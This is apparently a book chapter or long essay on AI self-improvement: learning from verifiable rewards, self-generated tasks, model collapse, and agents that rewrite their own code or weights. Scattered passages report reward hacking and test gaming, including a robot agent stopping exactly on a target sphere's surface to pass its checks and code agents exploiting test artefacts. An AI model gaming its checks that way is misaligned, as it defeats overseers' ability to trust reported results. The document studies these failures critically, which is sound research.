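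In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training that used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games. In matches of 100 games, it beat Stockfish 28 times and drew the other 72, and beat the shogi program Elmo 90 times with two draws and eight losses. It also won 60 of 100 games of Go against an earlier DeepMind program that had also learned by self-play. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network picked out the moves worth examining.

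DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game. The chess network takes an 8 × 8 board as input and selects from 4,672 possible moves, while the Go network takes a 19 × 19 board and selects from 362. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess can't play Go well. The general part of AlphaZero was therefore its learning procedure, which people had written.

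Training also relied heavily on the rules, which let the search try out moves without an opponent and scored every game instantly and without error. Few technical fields have anything comparable.

### Learning from answers that can be checked

For language models, the nearest substitute is a set of questions with known answers. STaR, a method that Zelikman, Wu and colleagues published in 2022, uses such a set to produce something that people haven't written, namely the reasoning:

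1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer to each question.
2. The program keeps the reasoning that led to a right answer.
3. Where the model was wrong, the program shows it the right answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads there.
4. Training adjusts the original model to imitate everything the program kept. The improved model then starts again from step 1.

A survey by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), *What Improves, Who Drives It*, lists several successors. One of them, V-STaR, also uses the wrong solutions, training a verifier on them.

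*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* learns from failures more directly. The reward is usually 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it isn't. In a common version, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average. If two attempts out of eight are right, the average reward is 0.25, so the right attempts score +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25 (some versions then rescale these scores). Training makes the tokens in the right attempts slightly more likely and those in the wrong attempts slightly less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

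Neither method checks the reasoning. A model that makes two mistakes that cancel out gets the full reward. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding answers alone doesn't ensure that the written reasoning supports the answer, or even that the answer depends on that reasoning.

### When checking is easier than solving

These methods work because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Factoring 11,413 by hand takes a while, but one multiplication confirms that 101 × 113 is right. Researchers call this difference the *generation–verification gap*.

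A model that solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time has a 94% chance of solving such a problem at least once in eight independent attempts (1 − 0.7^8). A perfect verifier could pick out the correct attempts, and the model could train on them.

Suppose the verifier now makes mistakes, accepting 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 300 are right, and the verifier accepts 270 of them, along with 70 of the 700 wrong ones. So 270 of the 340 accepted answers are right, or 79%, compared with 30% of all attempts.

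On harder problems, which the model solves only 1% of the time, the same verifier accepts nine right answers and 99 wrong ones, so only 8% of the training data is right. To get back to 79%, the verifier would have to accept no more than about one in 400 wrong answers. A verifier good enough for problems a model can nearly solve may therefore be useless for problems at the edge of its ability, which it most needs to learn from.

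Repeating the process would probably not solve this, because verifiers tend to make the same mistake whenever they are given the same answer. Suppose the retrained model reproduced the mixture of answers that the verifier had accepted. If the verifier's mistakes were random each time, every round would multiply the odds of a right answer by nine, and the model would go from 1% to 8%, then 45%, then 88%. If the mistakes were the same each time, all the model's remaining wrong answers after one round would be ones that the verifier accepts, so further rounds would remove none of them and the model would stay at 8%. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it steers the model toward whatever scores well, including wrong answers that the verifier accepts. EURISKO's heuristic that took credit for other heuristics' discoveries was an early example.

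### Models that set their own problems

STaR still needs people to supply the questions and answers. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, did without them by having one model both set and solve tasks about short Python programs. There are three kinds of task:

- Given a program and an input, predict the output.
- Given a program and an output, find an input that produces it.
- Given some inputs and outputs, write a program that fits them and also works on hidden examples.

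A computer runs each proposed program to find the true output. It rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages, or give different results when run twice. The model gets a reward for solving a task if its answer passes the check. For setting a task, it gets 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, but nothing if all of them succeed or all fail. It therefore gets 0.875 for setting a task that it solves once in eight attempts, and 0.125 for one that it solves seven times.

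The process started from a single program that returned its input unchanged. A version of Qwen2.5 with seven billion weights, already specialised for programming, improved its average score from 23.9 to 39.1 on six mathematics tests and from 56.6 to 61.6 on three coding tests. Comparable models trained on coding problems written by people gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics. Larger models gained more, with overall scores rising by 5.7 points for three billion weights and 13.2 for 14 billion.

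These gains may overstate how much the model taught itself. The "zero" in the name refers only to the final stage of training, since the model had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, a related Qwen model gained 21 points from random rewards, which suggests that some of the improvement here may have come from bringing out abilities the model already had. A Llama model, from a different family, gained only 3.2 points overall.

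Zhao and colleagues also tried training the model only to solve tasks, not to set better ones, which bears on whether the system got better at improving itself. With this training, the general-purpose Qwen2.5 model's score rose from 39.8 to 45.4, compared with 46.8 when it was trained to do both. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on the model learning to set better tasks.

Absolute Zero works only where a computer can run the answer. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this requirement too. They made two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer counts as correct. The Challenger's reward is highest when half the answers match that one, and it loses points for writing several similar questions at once. The Solver then trains on the questions where between three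 and seven of its ten answers matched the most common one.

At first this worked surprisingly well. These are the average mathematics scores of three sizes of Qwen3 after each round:

| Weights | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

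Every model improved sharply and then got worse, though the largest one started to decline later. Performance fell partly because the answers treated as correct became less reliable as the questions got harder. According to VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling*, the accuracy of those answers fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, judged against a stronger model.

The questions also got worse. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) reran R-Zero for longer and had GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model, check samples of the questions R-Zero generated. In the first round, 76.5% made sense. By the fifth, only 39.5% did, and the rest had missing conditions, contradictions or ambiguous terms.

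Huang and colleagues had expected the filter on agreement to remove bad questions, but it made the problem worse. Questions with a missing condition and questions that are hard but valid both tend to get scattered answers, so the filter can't distinguish them. After filtering, only 27.6% of the fifth-round questions were valid. To test whether invalid questions mattered, Li and colleagues trained one model on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set with the invalid questions repaired. The model trained on the repaired set finished at 49.9 and the other at 46.5.

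The Challenger had also started to repeat itself. Three types of question made up almost 60% of a sample from the fifth round. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares only wording, so the Challenger could avoid most of it by changing the numbers and phrasing. After ten rounds, the Solver's score was 11.6 points lower than before it started training.

Li and colleagues' own version lasted all ten rounds and scored highest in the last, 5.8 points above where it started. It rewards the Challenger only for questions that the Solver judges valid and that a frozen copy of the original model judges new. But the Solver first had to learn to recognise invalid questions, using examples that GPT-5.6 Sol had labelled.

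A small amount of human material can also help. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave the Challenger and Solver about 11,600 examples, 5% of a collection taken from the web. Their eight-billion-weight model averaged 56.7 across nine tests, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero and 56.0 for a model trained on the whole collection. A model half that size still scored below its counterpart trained on the whole collection. *D²Evo* (2026) reports beating both R-Zero and Absolute Zero with only about 1,400 labelled problems. These systems need much less outside help than their predecessors, but so far the ones that keep improving for longest have all had some.

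### Model collapse

R-Zero's shrinking range of questions resembles *model collapse*, the decline that occurs when each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's output. The simplest cause is sampling. If 1% of a model's texts mention some rare fact, and the next model trains on 100 of those texts, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it (0.99^100). Once the fact is gone, later generations cannot recover it. Real training sets are much larger, but they also contain many facts that are much rarer. Mistakes can also build up across generations, as they did in NELL's semantic drift.

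Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each successor on text from its predecessor. When prompted with a passage about medieval architecture, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. The decline was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original articles in every generation's training data.

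The outcome also depends on whether new data replaces the old or adds to it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a simple model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each generation is trained only on its predecessor's output, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so after 100 generations it is 100 times as large as after the first. If the data accumulates, each new generation's output is a smaller share of the total, and the error grows in proportion to the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ..., which never exceeds about 1.64.

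AlphaZero trained only on its own games, 44 million of them in chess, and kept improving. The rules determined the true result of every game, and the search found moves that the network alone would have missed. DeepMind also added randomness to its choice of moves so that it would keep trying new ones. Self-generated data is therefore not harmful in itself, but it becomes harmful when nothing outside the model corrects it and the data grows less varied.

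Voting among a model's own answers corrects its errors only weakly. The most common answer is often more accurate than a single attempt, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. This probably explains R-Zero's early gains. But when most attempts share an error, the vote selects that error and training reinforces it.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Even with a perfect verifier, a model can learn only from the right answers it produces. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on Absolute Zero, asked in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more likely to use the ones it has. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is right.

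A made-up example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters. Before training, a model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time but never solves B.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average success with one attempt | 10.5% | 45% |
| Average success with 256 attempts | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who asks once, but it has lost the ability to solve B.

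Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models (the versions before reinforcement learning) overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate run, the success rate with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the rate with 256 attempts fell. On a hard competition, the base model could also solve almost every problem that its trained version solved.

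The base models probably weren't just guessing, even though a mathematics answer may be only a small whole number. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved on one test, and found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 out of 25 problems. The pattern also held in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. By contrast, *distillation*, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions, let a model solve problems that its base model couldn't.

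If self-training did only this, each round would bring a model's single attempts closer to what its base model could do in hundreds of attempts, and then progress would stop until people supplied a better base model. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result. They suggested that better exploration might, since the number of possible texts is vast. AlphaZero, after all, started with no ability. But it chose among a few dozen legal moves in a typical chess position, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step.

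Nvidia researchers soon replied with *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on varied problems and used measures to keep its answers diverse. The trained model solved some tasks that its base model had failed in every attempt. It improved most where the base model was weakest, but on some mathematics tests its success rate with many attempts per problem still fell. So the limit on what a model can learn this way seems to depend partly on how people run the training.

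Later work tries to explain how a model could get past this limit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that problems just beyond a model's reach give it no training signal, because all its attempts fail. It proposes a curriculum in which learning from suitable problems brings harder ones within reach. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on simple subtasks lets a model combine them into solutions that the base model did not produce.

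This last argument makes the two sides look closer. Consider a problem with 20 steps, each of which the base model gets right half the time. It would solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model will solve the problem about 12% of the time. The base model could already do each step and, in principle, the whole problem, but no realistic number of attempts would have produced a full solution. Whether to call this a new ability is mostly a matter of definition. The model can now train on problems that used to give it no signal, which is what matters for bootstrapping.

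The dispute continued into late 2026. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares several explanations on hard competition problems and traces the benefit of reinforcement learning to a few decisions that the base model would not make, but it studies only one trained model. The proofs of famous open problems that year show that AI systems can produce mathematics nobody had written down before. They don't settle the dispute either, because those systems also had much larger base models and a great deal of computing time to search for each proof. To separate these effects, researchers would have to give the base models the same number of attempts and the same tools.

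### Which fields have a good verifier

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists test results, constraints, valid proofs and simulator scores among the checks that can serve as rewards. Fields differ greatly in how fast such checks are and how much they miss. The times here are rough:

| Field | Usual check | Time per check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | Proof checker | Seconds to minutes | Whether the formal statement says what people meant |
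| Programming | Compiler and tests | Seconds to minutes | Faults that no test covers |
| Chip design | Simulation, then manufacture | Hours to days, then months | Physical effects left out of the simulation |
| Machine-learning research | Training runs | Minutes to months | Whether a small result holds at a larger scale |
| Chemistry and biology | Laboratory experiments | Days to months | Effects hidden by noise or contamination |
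| Medicine | Clinical trials | Months to years | Rare or delayed harms |

In mathematics and programming, a model can make millions of attempts and get a fairly reliable check on each. These are also the fields in which AI has advanced fastest. In fields further down the table, a model can still learn from a simulator or from old experimental data, but it learns only what the simulator or the data represents correctly. Some of the most important judgements, such as which research question is worth a year's work, have no standard check.

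Researchers are trying to get models to generate their own problems in more fields. In *MM-Zero* (2026), a model writes code that draws pictures, then learns by answering questions about them. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), answering the questions requires a search engine. *SCOPE* (2026) covers tasks with no single right answer. Given an article about the cargo ship *El Faro*, its Challenger at first generated questions about which hurricane the ship was near when it sank and how many people died. Two rounds later, it generated a better question, though one whose answer no program can look up: whether the loss should be understood as an unavoidable accident or a preventable failure.

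The usual solution is to have another model judge the answer, as in *J-Zero* (2026). Such a judge can work in any field, but it may share the Solver's misconceptions, and the arithmetic of the 1% case applies to it in full. Liu and colleagues note that models sometimes make their work worse when they correct it without outside evidence, but can improve it when they have reliable information about where the errors are. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also names the quality of feedback as one of the central constraints on self-improvement.

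Transfer between fields might make up for some missing verifiers. Li and colleagues' system practised only on mathematics questions, but its average score rose from 58.8 to 62.7 on two coding tests and from 28.8 to 32.8 on three tests of general reasoning. These figures slightly overstate the improvement, because they come from whichever round scored best on the same tests. The tests also have answer keys, so they don't show whether practice in mathematics improves judgement in fields without answer keys.

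On this evidence, a system could teach itself much of the mathematics and programming used to build AI. It would learn more slowly about chips and large training runs, because each check is slow and expensive. To learn which experiments are worth running, it would have to rely mainly on transfer, human judgement, or waiting to see which ideas worked.

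## Does a system that rewrites itself get better at rewriting itself?

A system that can practise programming against a compiler and a set of tests can also practise on its own code. EURISKO modified its own code in the early 1980s and mostly introduced bugs. Language models write code far more reliably, and several research groups have built agents that repeatedly edit themselves and keep the changes that work. Most of these agents got better at their tasks, but it is much harder to tell whether they also got better at making further changes to themselves.

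### From proof to testing

The Gödel machine, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was worthwhile, is a design that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003. One part of it works on its task and another searches for proofs. It starts with axioms describing its hardware, its own code, its environment and its goal. It then works like this:

1. The proof searcher goes through possible proofs, looking for one which establishes that a particular rewrite would increase the machine's expected success.
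2. The proof has to compare the rewrite with leaving the code alone and searching for longer. A mediocre change therefore can't displace a better one that the machine would probably find soon.
3. When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine makes the change. It may replace any part of itself, including the proof searcher.

The design includes, from the start, a way for the system to improve how it improves itself, but it remains theoretical. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that nobody had a feasible way to build a fully self-rewriting solver until capable language-model agents arrived, and those agents don't use the proofs that the design requires.

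Some changes are easy to prove useful, such as a new sorting routine that might give the same results as the old one in fewer steps. An agent built around a language model can't prove in the same way that giving itself a tool for running tests would help. The benefit depends on how the model reacts to the tool and on what problems come up later, and nobody can write either of those down as axioms. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a testing tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. The paper concludes that proof is impossible in practice and replaces it with experiment. The agent makes the change, and a benchmark shows whether its score went up.

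A system that tests its own changes can adopt some that scored well only by luck. Suppose an agent tries 99 changes that have no effect on its ability, its score varies randomly from test to test, and it adopts any version that beats the best score so far. The second score has a one in two chance of being the highest yet, the third one in three, and so on. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate that such an agent would adopt about four useless changes on average (1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/100 ≈ 4.2). Its recorded score would rise with each adoption, but its expected score on a fresh test would stay the same. The most important results therefore come from held-out tasks, which nobody has used to train the system or to choose among its versions.

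### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine borrows its method of search from evolution:

1. It starts with a single coding agent, made of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing files.
2. In each round, it picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
3. The parent goes through the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a feature that would have helped, and adds the feature to its own code.
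4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a larger set.
5. Every agent that still works joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

Keeping the weaker agents was useful. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their parents, at rounds 4 and 56.

After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of bugs and requests from real software projects. A separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves finer editing tools and started making several attempts at a problem and using a model to choose the best. The underlying model's weights never changed, so all the gain came from the harness.

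Much of the improvement carried over to other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the older model, the original agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. Transfer between the benchmarks was uneven. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, but the agent evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench.

Zhang and colleagues argue that these agents must also have become better improvers, because rewriting one's own code is itself a coding task. To test this, they ran a version in which the original agent made every modification. The modified agents improved at first, but their gains soon tapered off, while the full system kept improving. Letting the improver change therefore seems to help.

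But an agent that scores well at coding doesn't necessarily produce agents that do. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which for this reason guides its search by the performance of all of an agent's descendants. The Darwin Gödel Machine was also limited to changing only part of its improver, because people had fixed how it tested and chose agents.

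### The swap test

Another weakness of the control with a frozen improver is that the two runs contain different agents after a few rounds, so the two improvers are no longer modifying the same agent. A *swap test* avoids this by giving an earlier and a later improver identical copies of one system and the same budget, then measuring how well the resulting systems do on held-out tasks.

Here is an invented example. An agent that solves 40% of held-out tasks rewrites itself for ten rounds and ends up solving 60%. Researchers then take the improver it started with and the one it ended with, and give each of them 20 attempts to improve a copy of each agent:

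| Agent to be improved | Result with the original improver | Result with the tenth-round improver |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent (40%) | 48% | 48% |
| Tenth-round agent (60%) | 63% | 63% |

The agent is 20 points better, but the improver is exactly as good as before. The gains fell from 8 points at the start of the run to 3 at the end because the later agent was harder to improve, though someone who saw only the run might think the improver had got worse. If the new improver had taken the 60% agent to 66%, it would have been better than the old one, even though a gain of 6 points is still smaller than the first gain of 8.

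Growing gains can be misleading in the same way, because a fixed improver may reach versions of the system that are easier to improve. Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove that if each version of a system only ever appears with its own improver, more runs can never distinguish a better improver from a system that is easier to improve. Improvers have to be compared on identical copies of a system, because two agents that both solve 60% of tasks may still have very different room for improvement.

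### HyperAgents

The Darwin Gödel Machine relied on the assumption that doing its task and modifying itself require the same skill. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this assumption. They point out that an agent that gets better at writing poetry won't necessarily get better at editing its own code. Their system, HyperAgents, combines two agents in one program. The *task agent* does the work, and the *meta agent* rewrites the program, including its own code. HyperAgents keeps the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, and people still set the rules for testing agents and choosing parents.

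They ran it for 100 rounds on two very different tasks at once. In one, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. In the other, it writes the reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot. During the run the robot had to walk forward, but the final test was to get its body as high as possible. These are the median scores over five runs on held-out tasks:

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
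|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| HyperAgents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| HyperAgents with a frozen meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine as built for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The original agent's score of zero is misleading because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the rise to 0.710 came from learning the right format. The lead over the manually adapted version was not statistically significant, though matching it without manual work is still an achievement. On Polyglot, HyperAgents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine.

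Some of the changes were to the improver. The meta agents wrote a tracker to compare scores across generations and a memory to store conclusions and plans. According to one note, the latest correction to the paper reviewer had gone too far, leaving an agent that accepted 94% of papers. The next edit set stricter criteria for rejection.

To test whether such changes helped elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues moved the agents to a new field, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. Each meta agent had 50 rounds to improve a task agent but could not itself change. Starting from the original task agent, the original meta agent achieved a median gain of zero, while a meta agent that had evolved on papers and robots achieved 0.620. When the original meta agent started from the evolved task agent instead, the gain was only 0.100.

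This is a swap test across fields, and probably the best evidence so far that an improver can get better in a way that isn't tied to one subject. But the starting grader also scored zero because of its output format, so much of the 0.620 may come from noticing and repairing a formatting fault. An improver that is good at this may be no better at finding subtler improvements.

The advantage also faded when the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds. Systems that began with evolved agents reached 0.640 and those that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could easily be chance. Experience in other fields seems to have given a head start that systems without it could make up. An evolved meta agent raised the accuracy of a strong human-designed grader on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%, which is a more realistic picture of what it could add to a system that already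 worked.

### AIDE²

A harder test of the same idea comes from Weco AI, a company that sells an agent for improving code. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system with two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a piece of code's score, such as the accuracy of a machine-learning program, until it has spent a fixed budget in dollars. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code. AIDE² keeps a rewrite only if the new research agent's solutions do better on data that the research agent never sees. Because the budget is fixed, an agent can't score better simply by spending more.

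In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, of which AIDE² accepted seven. The research agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two other runs accepted two and four rewrites. On average, about four of 99 useless rewrites would be accepted, so these counts alone are weak evidence that the accepted rewrites were improvements.

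The results on other benchmarks are more convincing. The final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks that were not used to choose the rewrites. One was a physics-based weather model, a kind of problem absent from the tasks used in the run. The evolved agents arrived at nearly the same changes to it on every attempt, while the engineers' agent reached a comparable solution at most once.

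Many of the accepted changes are ones an experienced engineer might make. The original agent always worked on its best solution so far and put the full history of its attempts into every prompt. The final agent divides its effort among five strategies, from cautious to aggressive, and includes only a short summary of past attempts. This makes its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter on the held-out benchmarks, so it could make more attempts. But some of the new code does nothing. Srikanth and colleagues found that a rule meant to guard against lucky scores had never changed which solution the agent chose.

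The agent also cheated less, although nobody had selected for that. In a separate test, agents had to speed up small pieces of code for graphics chips. The speed-up was largely an artefact of the test in 32% of cases, down from 55%, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent. In one task, a single failed case made the scoring script crash on every case, and the evolved agent repaired the script instead of exploiting the flaw.

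The improver stayed the same throughout the eight-day run. The engineers' agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, made every rewrite, while the research agents it rewrote ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. So the run shows a fixed improver making better research agents. Srikanth and colleagues then ran what they call an ignition test, in which they promoted one of the evolved research agents to the outer loop and compared it with the engineers' agent. Both started from the same research agent and had 50 steps, and each made three runs.

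The research agents finished at 0.780 with the evolved improver and at 0.782 with the engineers' improver. The evolved improver got close to its final level after about 20 steps instead of 40, which might mean it was more efficient. But results varied too much for three runs with each improver to show whether it was, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. They considered more runs too expensive. Evidence about improvers costs much more than evidence about products, because each data point requires an entire run of the loop.

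### How often researchers run this test

Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 114 studies that built and tested a self-improving system and used "recursive self-improvement" or a similar phrase in the title or abstract. The search went up to 17 October 2026. In 90 of the studies, the researchers applied the phrase to their own system. Of these 90, 60% reported results on tasks not used to choose between versions, but only 22% had run the whole loop at least twice and tested the results independently.

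Twenty-six of the 90 claimed that their improver had got better. Twenty-three of these supported the claim with a comparison, which nearly always favoured the new method. Only four compared an earlier improver with a later one from the same starting point and with the same budget. Three more used the same starting point but did not state that the budgets were equal, and seven compared a changing improver with a frozen one. The remaining nine tested something else, such as the effect of freezing the part of the system that judges its work.

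The four swap tests are mildly encouraging. In the test of a system called MetaRSI, the original improver raised the score of a copy of the starting system by 4.9 points, and the updated improver raised it by 7.2. In the STOP test, the updated improver helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. The updated improver did better in the other two tests, but in one of them, MASS, the same model acted as agent, judge and improver, and MASS's scores stayed flat on two benchmarks that a computer could check.

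Several of the studies also show that a loop can go wrong even in improving the product. In one robotics project, changes kept passing their tests for 123 rounds, but the robot never completed its task. The test counted the arm as having reached its target if it was anywhere inside a sphere, and the agent had learned to stop exactly on the surface. This is another verifier error, and it occurred even though the loop had several checks.

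The audit has weaknesses. An AI assistant did the first reading of every paper. When a person independently reread 30 of them, the two disagreed on 177 points, and a third reader sided with the person on 174. The assistant was too generous, so the true share of studies that test on untouched tasks may be closer to the 45% found in the human-checked sample. The count of four is more reliable because an independent coder checked all the comparisons of improvers without seeing the earlier verdicts. But it covers only papers that use the phrase, and it is already slightly out of date. The audit didn't count HyperAgents as a swap test because its transfer experiment moved the task agent along with the meta agent, but the version of *Hyperagents* dated 3 November 2026 reports the results of moving each separately.

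### Models that change their own weights

All of these systems rewrote the code around a model. Most of what a model can do comes from its weights, so a system that could improve those weights might improve itself much more.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, a method that lets a model write its own study notes. Given a passage, the model writes out what follows from it, and a standard training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to fit these notes. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. When a set of notes leads to better answers, further training makes the model more likely to write similar notes.

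Training on the passage alone raised the share of questions a model with seven billion weights answered only from 32.7% to 33.5%. Training with notes the model wrote itself raised it to 39.7% before the model had practiced writing them, and to 47.0% after two rounds of practice. That was slightly above the 46.3% it reached with notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. Practice improved the model's ability to learn, because it became better at preparing material for itself.

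Further rounds brought little more, though. As the model trained on one passage after another, its scores on earlier ones fell, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In a second experiment, the share of successful updates on visual puzzles rose from 20% to 72.5%, but the test had only eight puzzles, all chosen because a model of that size could solve them with the right training. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that the model could choose only its training data and a few settings, which a fixed procedure then turned into new weights. People also supplied questions for every passage.

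In two papers from November 2026, a model edits its weights directly instead of using a training algorithm. As a simplified example of the usual edit, suppose the average list of numbers from one layer is (3, 1) before a wrong answer and (1, 1) before a correct one. Only the first number differs, so the model might change the layer's weights to halve that number and check whether its answers improve. Real lists have thousands of numbers, and the difference is usually spread across many of them.

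In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave the 27-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5 access to its own weights, a Python session and 20 chances to run itself. Its best edit raised its score on 490 new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions, and two of the other three produced a clear gain. At least part of the improvement came from the edited model getting stuck repeating itself less often. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times until it ran out of space.

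The model could also repair a damaged copy of itself. Fan and colleagues overwrote a small block of the copy's weights with random noise, after which the copy solved almost nothing. The undamaged model was told only that some values were corrupt. It found the faulty block and wrote new values. The repaired copy solved 33% of the mathematics problems and regained 83% of the original accuracy on image tasks.

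Smaller models did badly with the same tools. The two-billion-weight model made no edits, and the nine-billion-weight model submitted an edit that cut its score from 47.5% to zero. A system seems to need some minimum ability before it can usefully edit itself, as STOP's results with weaker models also suggest. But Fan and colleagues started every session from the original weights, so an edited model never made the next edit.

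In *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026), Qwen3.8-27B wrote eight candidate edits to itself. The edit that scored highest on 500 hidden problems was applied, and the edited model itself wrote the next eight. Over five generations, the score on those problems rose by 1.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0 percentage points. On 500 other problems that weren't used to choose edits, the score rose by 1.45 points in total, from 76.3% to 77.75%.

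The 1.45-point gain is 29 more right answers out of 2,000, counting four answers to each problem, so some of it may be luck. The gain on the selection test was larger, at 2.5 points, as one would expect since each pick was the best of eight noisy scores. The gains may have shrunk because the easy fixes were made first, so they don't show that the model was getting worse at editing itself. To test that, Zhang and Li would have to compare how well the original model and the last one edit the same weights.

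### How far the gains reach

A system that bootstraps itself across fields needs improvements that survive a change of task. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SelfImprove-Bench*, built a test for this out of six games, two for each of three abilities: exploring, planning and reasoning. They took three systems that improve themselves in different ways. ACE edits a playbook of advice, AHE edits its prompts, tools and other code, and the third is HyperAgents. Each system practised on one game at a time, which gives 18 combinations of system and game. Xu and colleagues then tested the results on a ladder of increasingly unfamiliar tasks:

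| Test after practising on one game | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The same tasks again | 10 of 18 improved, 8 got worse |
| New tasks in the same game at the same difficulty | 16 of 18 improved |
| Harder tasks in the same game | 14 of 18 improved |
| Another game that needs the same ability | 9 of 18 improved, 7 got worse |
| A game that needs a different ability | 5 of 8 improved (HyperAgents only) |

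The gains on new tasks are good evidence that the systems had learned something about the game beyond the tasks they practised on. Oddly, they often did worse on tasks they had already seen. Some of these losses are tiny, such as a fall from 0.432 to 0.420, and may be noise, but in one game AHE fell from 0.903 to 0.728 on old tasks while improving on new ones. Each system keeps changing after it has dealt with a task, so a later edit can undo an earlier one.

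Transfer between games was erratic. All three systems got better at the reasoning game Sweepmine after practising on Hero, another reasoning game, but practising on Sweepmine made them slightly worse at Hero. In the best case, HyperAgents did better at a farming game after practising on a combat game than after practising on the farming game itself. Practice also sometimes carried over to a different ability, as when agents that had practised on the farming game beat agents that had practised on the reasoning games directly.

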